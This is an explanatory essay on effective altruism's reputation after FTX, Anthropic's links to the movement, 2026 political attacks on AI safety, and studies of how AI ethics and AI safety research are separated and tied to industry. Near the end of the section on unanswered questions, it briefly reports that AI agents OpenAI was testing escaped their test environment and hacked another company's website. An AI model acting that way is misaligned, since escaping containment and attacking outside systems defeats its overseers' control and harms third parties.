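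He had also noticed that part of his earlier enthusiasm was a hope that AI would arrive soon and fix the things that made him anxious. Therapy turned out to work better. When a reader suspected him of rationalising a decision to give up, he answered that keeping the name after he had stopped doing the work would be more of a rationalisation. He gave up the name while still considering AI the most important thing in the near future, so the name may be a poor guide to what a person believes.

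### How the name sounds to a stranger

Some people accept the ideas but decline the name because of how others will interpret it. One newcomer, who joined well after the FTX scandal, said at a first meetup that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist or a rationalist. The newcomer thought strangers would picture somebody who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech or finance, rather than somebody who thinks carefully about where to give money. Another member compared this to the position of a liberal Episcopalian, who might change the subject rather than identify as a Christian to someone who has only ever heard of Mormons.

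Accepting the name also risks making a researcher seem partisan. Listeners discount a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series, but they would take it more seriously from someone who merely follows baseball. Politicians may likewise discount a warning about extinction from an AI safety researcher who identifies with a movement.

This is a sensible worry for a researcher who really doesn't belong to a movement. But a member's forecasts don't improve when he drops the label. If belonging to the movement does bias people's judgement, hiding it only deprives listeners of a reason for caution.

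### After FTX

Many people who had been happy to call themselves effective altruists began to say "EA-adjacent" after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. One member estimated that effective altruists had more than $40 billion behind them before the collapse and lost over half of it within three days. AFP reports that the movement had grown steadily until then and that several difficult years followed.

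In 2025 a member argued on the forum that keeping a distance from the name was a kind of trauma. People who had watched a student philosophy club become a worldwide movement then saw it disgraced in a few days. They assumed everyone else was thinking about the disgrace as much as they were, but outsiders were mostly interested in Bankman-Fried's business, lifestyle and political donations, and many had never heard of effective altruism. The member also thought the distancing was unconvincing, because anyone could see the same people working on the same problems for the same reasons.

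Trauma can't be the whole explanation, because some members had called themselves "adjacent" years earlier, and a British member recalled that many people working on the movement's causes avoided the name before 2020. People also have more ordinary incentives to avoid it. Someone can lose a job over a name with a bad reputation, and more effective altruists now work close to political power, where candour is risky.

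One member said they might describe themselves as adjacent to effective altruism because they were worried about future jobs, wanted the person in front of them to like them, or were comparing themselves with a "typical" effective altruist who believes all of it. They admitted that they couldn't tell which reason was the real one, and that people tend to choose the most flattering story. This is a good reason to be cautious about everyone's stated motives, including the more philosophical ones.

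If respected members drop the name, the public will associate the movement even more with Bankman-Fried, and those who keep the name will suffer more from the association. During the 2025 debate, one member announced that they were still an effective altruist, not adjacent to anything, and that being "extremely against embezzling people" was quite compatible with that.

### What Anthropic's leaders have said

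Much of that debate was about Anthropic. In a 2025 story in *Wired*, its president, Daniela Amodei, said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology," adding that she was not an expert on it and that the term seemed a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write the principles for its AI model Claude, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes these remarks as part of an effort by Anthropic to distance itself from effective altruism.

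In March 2025 a forum member responded with a list of ties:

- **Pledges and advice.** Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.
- **Family and friends.** He once shared a house with Karnofsky, who is now Daniela Amodei's husband and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Askell used to be married to MacAskill.
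- **Investors.** Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, were all major donors to the movement and early investors in Anthropic.
- **Governance.** Anthropic has a trust that can exercise significant control over the company. Its members at the time included Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a former managing director of GiveWell.

Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that TIME found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has ever identified as an effective altruist.

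The member who compiled the list complained that the Amodeis had made the connection sound slight when anybody could check it, and now trusted Anthropic less to be honest when more was at stake. The member had no objection to the Amodeis declining the name.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist partly agreed. The employee called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than an effective altruist organisation, and wished its public statements were less evasive. But the employee also thought a journalist looking for the most damaging quotations can make anyone look bad. Another reader suggested that such answers are a polite way of saying "I don't want to talk about this" and nobody should take them literally. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists, so treating the company as a branch of the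 movement would be misleading.

Daniela Amodei is the best authority on whether she identifies as an effective altruist, but the rest of her answer is weaker. She is married to a founder of GiveWell and must know far more about the movement than most people, and the movement's central charity still uses the supposedly outdated name. A commenter quoted what appeared to be the couple's 2017 wedding page, which described them both as excited about effective altruism. Others considered this unfair. One person who recruits for the movement said that candidates had turned down senior jobs because they feared this sort of scrutiny.

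She later gave TIME a better answer, comparing herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some ways but has no political affiliation. Some forum readers welcomed this as more accurate, while others thought Anthropic had changed its line only because people laughed at the first answer. Both could be right. She acknowledged shared ideas and denied membership, which fits the known facts, but she could have said this the first time.

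### How the name became an accusation

While people close to the movement argued about whether to use its name, opponents began using it against them. From 2023, reporters in Washington wrote about policy fellows paid by effective altruist funders, including one in Senator Heinrich's office. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes "a small army of adherents" who came to dominate how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner published an investigation into a nonprofit with links to the movement that had placed fellows in key government offices. These stories were about money and access, which voters have good reason to ask about, whatever they think of AI.

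*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much broader claim the same month, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and put their total spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor on her map, replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it funds nonpartisan work on managing them.

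Sacks argued that the money had changed public opinion, citing polls in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in each, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of his grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. This agrees with the message test in which extinction was the least persuasive theme, and both suggest that a campaign about extinction would be a poor way to frighten the public.

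In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, brought effective altruism into a contract dispute with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO apologises for leaked memo criticising Trump* quotes Dario Amodei on the two military uses of its models that the company had refused to allow, which were fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Hegseth accused Anthropic of using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the armed forces into submission, and mocked its "defective altruism". His department then designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain, which Anthropic said it would challenge in court. Someone could object to both uses on civil liberties grounds without ever having thought about extinction.

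The largest campaign followed in September. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how right-wing users of X suspected a coordinated campaign and began to trace the funding of nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models. By this account, the name effective altruism kept turning up.

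Trump's officials soon took up the theme. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reports. Trump himself called the danger a hoax. In posts quoted by Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change, and that the public would soon learn they worked for America's enemies, or at least for people without the public's "best interests" in mind. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, concluded that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

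A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there, although AFP and others have called it a White House memo. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". (Some effective altruists do campaign for the welfare of farmed shrimp.) The memo lists both Amodeis among the people who built the network and calls their family ties "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but doesn't directly link any of them to Dario Amodei.

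Effective altruism also has critics beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* attacks the movement from the left, arguing that its longtermist branch lets very rich people present the pursuit of wealth and power as a step towards a better world. On the right, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote in a post quoted by Yáñez-Richards that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everybody else for their own good.

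### The movement's replies

Peter Singer thought at first that the Department of War's slogan was satire. In a column published in Spanish as *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"), he wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion donated to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. He added that concern about AI is older than the movement, since Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might supplant their makers.

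Robinson, speaking for the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Robinson had a seat on Anthropic's trust in 2025, so he is not an independent source on how separate the movement and the company are. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, which he considers a good thing even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

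Ordinary members disagreed about how to respond. After Hegseth's attack, one wrote that they had never been prouder to be part of the movement. Another replied that the movement already had a poor reputation with about half of the American political spectrum, and that celebrating the insult would worsen it. A politically conservative member was angry at Sacks for portraying a conservative AI safety group as a front for effective altruists.

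### Whom the accusation covers

Suspicion of ties to effective altruism extends even to that group, Humans First. Its leader is Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, and it published a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asks whether she might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists launched. On this view, a person can apparently serve effective altruism without knowing it, so disclaiming the label could not clear them of suspicion.

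Some of Trump's own staff also worry about AI. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met other officials almost daily for months to discuss the risks and possible safeguards. Bessent feared that cyberattacks using AI could wreck the banking system. In a Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and very few of them can be effective altruists. Nolan and Forlini also write that public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, though the campaign may not be the cause.

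The accusers are right about some of the people they name. Dario Amodei signed an early pledge and was part of the movement's social circle, but it is a stretch to call him one of its founders, as some of Trump's allies do. The memo first lists his friends and family, then associates him with opinions about shrimp and abortion that he may not hold. This confuses the social and intellectual meanings of the label. The list of his ties is good evidence of whom he knows, some evidence of what he believes about charity, and very little evidence of his views on abortion.

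Amodei's case also suggests that declining the name gives little protection from political attack. He had denied membership for years, and the adviser still portrayed him as the movement's main representative. The denials may even have helped his critics, who could say he was hiding his ties. Declining the name may work better for less prominent people, because nobody is likely to look into their connections. A junior official who has been to one conference has more reason to keep quiet about it now than before September 2026.

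### What it leaves unanswered

Sacks, Hegseth and the memo's author were mostly making claims about people, which can't by themselves show that AI is safe. Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". The Economist's editors remark that critics find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". Some accusers openly set the ideas aside. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accuses effective altruist charities of paying recent graduates to recruit undergraduates, and describes ethical theory as "not at issue here".

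If the same few donors pay for hundreds of organisations that warn about AI, we shouldn't count their warnings as hundreds of independent ones. Weiss-Blatt, who mapped the funding, calls the result top-down rather than a grassroots movement. To the extent that she is right, the number of worried organisations is weaker evidence of danger. The funding doesn't change the quality of their arguments, though, or the weight of warnings from people the donors don't pay. Adelstein also disputes how coordinated these groups are, since many of them share little more than a vocabulary.

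Each side can also accuse the other of self-interest. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that Anthropic would profit from the restrictions its leaders recommend, such as limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and the company's recent share offering gives them more to gain. Sacks's investment firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups that might lose from regulation, and some of his colleagues in the administration looked into whether he could profit by blocking it. Anthropic's leaders and Sacks both have an interest in the outcome, so an outsider who judged by motive alone would have to ignore both.

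The objections to the movement's ethics are more substantial, but they don't address whether AI is dangerous. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" that subordinates family, God and country to utility. People who put family first still have reason to ask whether AI endangers their families.

The administration's best argument is that slowing down would let China take the lead. This could be true even if AI is very dangerous, because the argument is about the downside of caution. Trump did address the danger when he told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over", but he followed this only by calling the whole thing a hoax. A serious reply would have to deal with events such as those Singer and The Economist mention. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked another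 company's website. On 28 September it scrapped the release of a new model that had appeared too dangerous in testing.

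## How separate are AI ethics and AI safety in practice?

To find out how far AI ethics and AI safety have separated, researchers have looked at who writes papers together, what those papers discuss, and how people in the two fields describe their work. People's opinions of a movement aren't enough to tell, because they can reject it in print and still work with its members every day, or have no quarrel with it and never meet one.

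### Who writes papers with whom

In the largest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

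They sorted these papers by vocabulary. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. About 45 per cent of papers were pure safety, 46 per cent were pure ethics, and the rest used terms from both lists. They labelled each author the same way, using the terms in all of that author's papers.

In network research, homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. If two fields are the same size and researchers choose co-authors regardless of field, about 5 of every 10 co-author ties will join people from the same field, because half of the available co-authors belong to it. If 8 of 10 ties join people from the same field, something is keeping the fields apart.

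Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of ties among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stayed inside one field. Their percentages for each field imply that, of every 100 ties, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had paired up at random, only about 51 would have stayed inside one field.

But some of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned each author a field using the same papers that create the ties between authors. If two people have each written two papers, including a joint one about safety, then at least half of each person's papers are about safety. Neither can count as mainly an ethics researcher, even if they choose their topics at random. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks in which they had shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the ties, but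 neither check removes this problem. They would have needed to shuffle the topics among the papers and then label the authors again.

The two groups also overlap more than the headline figure suggests. Fewer than one paper in ten used terms from both lists, but 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers used terms from both across their work. Some of that overlap may be accidental because the lists are broad. For example, "explainability" counts as a safety term, but ethics researchers use it too.

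Roytburg and Miller argue that a small number of people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0 per cent of these chains. But the figure was 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Well-connected people appear in many chains in any network, so this is only weak evidence that links between the two fields depend unusually heavily on a few people.

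They also counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of at most five steps. Among pairs with one person from each field, 16.9 per cent were connected, against 21.5 per cent in the shuffled networks, which points to some separation. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were connected, compared with 23.6 per cent within safety. By this measure, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. This looks more like one fairly dense field, safety, and a set of scattered groups in ethics than like two solid camps.

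### What the papers discuss

Researchers can engage with a field's ideas without writing papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such engagement in 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including many that had not been peer reviewed. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined ideas from both.

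Of the papers, 95.4 per cent scored low on both counts. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't show that it was deliberate. Researchers studying how a robot handles faulty sensors, for example, have no particular reason to discuss wrongful arrests.

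The remaining 163 papers are more revealing. The table gives them as a share of each field's papers.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its way of seeing the problem | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Combines topics from both without discussing the disagreement | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Discusses the disagreement and looks for common ground | 1.19% | 2.14% |

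Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side outright. This fits the public debate, where most of the refusals have come from ethics researchers. But only 26 of the 1,775 ethics papers rejected safety outright, so the refusals that attract attention are rare in the research.

The scoring was also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and agreement was initially modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

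AI ethics and AI safety researchers study some of the same problems. One is that it is hard to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. Ethics researchers tend to ask what explanation would help someone challenge a decision, while safety researchers try to understand what happens inside the model so that they can monitor and control it. Researchers in both fields also distrust the tests that developers use to measure AI systems, and look for ways to stop people misusing those systems.

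The fields overlap most on how to give an AI system human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Among the papers that looked for common ground, 31 per cent dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the papers that looked for common ground dealt with making systems robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

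*AI safety for everyone* (2025), an earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, argued that much safety research has no link to existential risk. Their later collection supports this, since a good deal of it concerns noisy data, software bugs and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. An engineer who makes a car's cameras work in fog is doing safety research, but she may have no opinion about human extinction. If she says she isn't part of the existential-risk community, she may mean only that she works on other problems.

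A broad enough definition of AI safety would remove the divide between it and AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, every study of a biased hiring algorithm is safety research. They find that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field, so the boundary between ethics and safety depends partly on who is using the word "safety".

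### How the safety community keeps to itself

Conference records miss much of what safety researchers do, because many of them publish elsewhere. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the community around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk through its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that its overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge.

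They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. These discussions persuade her to work on risks from AI, so she takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. At each stage, she gets advice from the same people whose research she reads.

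Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that members post research on forums without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly because they think it is urgent. Many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and they tended to read the same few books.

This is more useful as a description of one community than of everyone in AI safety. Ahmed said the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body. Anyone who starts there will find many effective altruists. The team also chose not to study AI ethics in the same depth. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and favourite books, and their community may be just as hard for a newcomer to join.

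Some people inside the field make similar complaints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own system of training, funding and publishing because universities were too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in frontier AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of this system, so the outlet had little to gain from the criticism.

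David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until recently most academics dismissed research on controlling advanced AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Safety researchers outside universities also kept their distance from academics. In a 2023 forum post, Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy.

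Only the first of these reasons is about a closed circle, but all of them have drawbacks. Researchers who study language at universities complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, kept reinventing existing methods because they hadn't read the earlier work. Outsiders may also be less likely to catch mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten safety papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie did not run the same check on ethics papers.

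Some readers of Transformer thought the criticism was a few years out of date. They pointed out that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to attract academics. One reader doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. Saphra herself said safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, which suggests that the old suspicion is fading.

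Members of a closed community can also disagree a great deal. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is an AI takeover. An outsider can't safely guess what someone thinks will go wrong just from knowing that they work in AI safety.

### Ideology, training, venue or money

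Co-authorship data can show that two groups work apart, but not why. An ethics researcher trained in law and a safety researcher trained in mathematics may never write a paper together because they consider each other's politics dangerous, attend different conferences, depend on funders who want different topics, or can't follow each other's methods. The data would look the same in each case.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields study overlapping topics. Ideology may still play a part, since people who care about the same problem can refuse to work with each other. Their data also contain nothing about labels, so a researcher who has publicly denounced effective altruism looks the same in the network as one who has never heard of it.

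The best evidence on researchers' training comes from *Studying People to Study AI*, a narrower study of the use of human participants in AI research. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical, social and governance researchers largely agreed on how serious four possible harms from AI were, including human extinction.

The interviewees disagreed more about methods. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying real people than social researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines the least. Some thought qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate, and others disliked how messy data about people can be. One interviewee, a philosopher or ethicist, said of the two fields that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

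This suggests that training separates some people who agree about the dangers. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the two fields together. Researchers who want nothing to do with the other field would probably stay away, so we can't learn from the study how much ideology matters to them.

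The interviews also show that supervisors and budgets can separate people who have no dispute over values. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, because their supervisor wanted better benchmark scores. Another researcher had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000. One interviewee estimated that a paper that needs only computers costs less than $1,000.

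Money may also affect which field dominates when the two meet. A governance researcher said of the IASEAI conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". This is one person's impression, and the survey gives it only limited support. Researchers in every discipline reported similar shortages of time, money and participants for human studies, though the survey did not cover their overall budgets.

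### Proposals to join the fields

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share tests, conferences and methods. A shared test might require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Conferences could run joint sessions and have reviewers from both fields judge the papers. Interpretability researchers could help audit systems for discrimination, and ethics researchers could show safety researchers how to involve the public in deciding which values an AI system should follow.

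Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have the more modest aim of getting researchers to work on shared problems without first settling their moral and political differences. They think a healthy field should keep some of those differences. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind, which may put off the researchers who most want to avoid ties to companies.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's best argument for cooperation is that solving a problem in one field can cause a problem in the other. For example, methods that make a language model produce less toxic speech can also bias it against marginalised groups. A safety team that measures only toxicity would count this as a success, while an ethics team that measures only bias might not know why the model became more biased. They propose studying such safeguards together and recording who is harmed when the safeguards conflict. They also suggest joint work on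 what happens when many AI systems interact, which only six of the 163 papers discussed.

Bringing researchers from both fields to the same conference may not be enough to integrate the fields. Roytburg and Miller observe that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that the association's attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year".

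## How much AI research has ties to big tech?

Estimates of the share of AI research with ties to technology companies range from about a tenth to nearly all. Much of that range comes from differences in what the studies count. Some researchers count only papers that acknowledge company funding, while others count every professor who was once a company intern. The studies also use different lists of companies.

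### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) made an early and much-quoted estimate in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched their websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They left out companies such as Sony, Oracle and Netflix, and including them could only have raised the figures.

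Abdalla and Abdalla used two definitions of a tie. The narrower one, direct funding, covered professors who had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies. The wider one added professors whose doctoral or postdoctoral work a company had helped fund, and those who had ever worked for one, even as a consultant or intern. In the table, the first percentage covers only professors with enough public information to classify. The percentage in brackets covers the whole group and counts unclassified professors as having no tie.

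| Professors | Number | Direct funding, ever | Any tie, ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% (29%) | 84% (47%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% (36%) | 88% (56%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper, 2015–2020 | 49 | 58% (39%) | 97% (65%) |

The most striking figure, 97 per cent, stands for 32 professors out of 33. Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their careers to classify, so the true share could be anywhere from 65 to 98 per cent. For direct funding across all computer science professors, the possible range is 29 to 73 per cent. (The 88 per cent for AI professors is less reliable, because the counts for the four universities add up to 61 people with ties, while the published total is 75.)

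The share of ethics researchers with ties to big tech rises from 58 to 97 per cent if the definition includes any past tie, not just grants. But even the definition based on grants is broad, since it includes a single award from fifteen years ago. The share of professors who held a company grant at the time of the study can't have been higher than these figures and was probably much lower.

Ethics researchers were no more likely to have had direct funding than AI professors in general, at 58 per cent for both. Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider group because companies might simply be interested in AI, whether or not the research concerned ethics. Their figures show that company money was common in these departments, but offer little evidence that companies singled out the people who study AI's harms.

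Some later papers have overstated these findings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites them as showing that the large majority of computer science faculty have been funded or employed by companies, although Abdalla and Abdalla warned that four elite universities can't represent all academics. The Grey Hoodie Project also covered 17 opinion pieces about AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had an author with a past or present tie to big tech. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that result as 59 per cent of papers on the subject in "top AI journals".

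### The tobacco comparison

The project's name alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which boasted in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco, and the council turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive.

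Abdalla and Abdalla find four aims behind the tobacco money: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities did, to shape the questions individual scientists asked, and to find academics who might be useful. They then look for a parallel to each aim among technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016, and some of its non-profit members complained that they had no power in it. Companies sponsored the field's conferences. Leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

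These examples show that technology companies have had the same opportunities as tobacco companies, but they are much weaker evidence of the same purpose. We know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release their internal documents, and nobody has a comparable collection for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that damage to a democracy is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. But they point out that Google itself has treated funding as a reason to dismiss research. It rejected critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, was paying for it.

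### Company authors at AI conferences

Company authors are easier to count than company grants, because papers list their authors' employers. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 of the most cited machine learning papers from two conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The share with a company author rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 71 per cent in 2018 and 2019. If company funding also counts as a tie, the share rose from 43 to 79 per cent. An automated count of all papers at the two conferences found much lower shares with a company author, 10 per cent in 2005 and 30 and 35 per cent in 2019. The most cited papers were therefore about twice as likely to have a company author as the average paper.

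*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on how computers process human language and found that just under 28 per cent had at least one author from a for-profit company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. Fewer than 3 per cent of the papers had only company authors, so most of these ties are collaborations with people at universities or other non-commercial institutions. Company authors were more common at prestigious conferences than at workshops, where they appeared on 18 per cent of papers.

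*The Elephant in the Room* (2023) found authors from the 100 largest technology companies on 3 per cent of papers at EMNLP, one of those conferences, in 2013–2015 and about 25 per cent in 2019–2021. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found company authors on 44 of 100 papers sampled from the 2022 conference. It presents this as a continuation of the earlier rise, but it counted for-profit companies of any size, so some of the increase may come from the broader definition. Because the sample was only 100 papers, the true share could also be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

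### AI ethics conferences

No one appears to have published a count of how many authors at FAccT, the main conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems, have ties to companies. More broadly, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) reports a limited understanding of how far industry engages in research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects.

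*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies from one part of AI research, the work on how companies try to develop AI responsibly. About 20 per cent of the studies had an author from industry, and 87 per cent had one from a university.

More is known about who runs and funds FAccT. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Google sponsored all of its first three conferences, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, counted at least nine steering committee members and at least one executive committee member who listed a technology company as their affiliation. The conference's 2021 sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, but also the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations.

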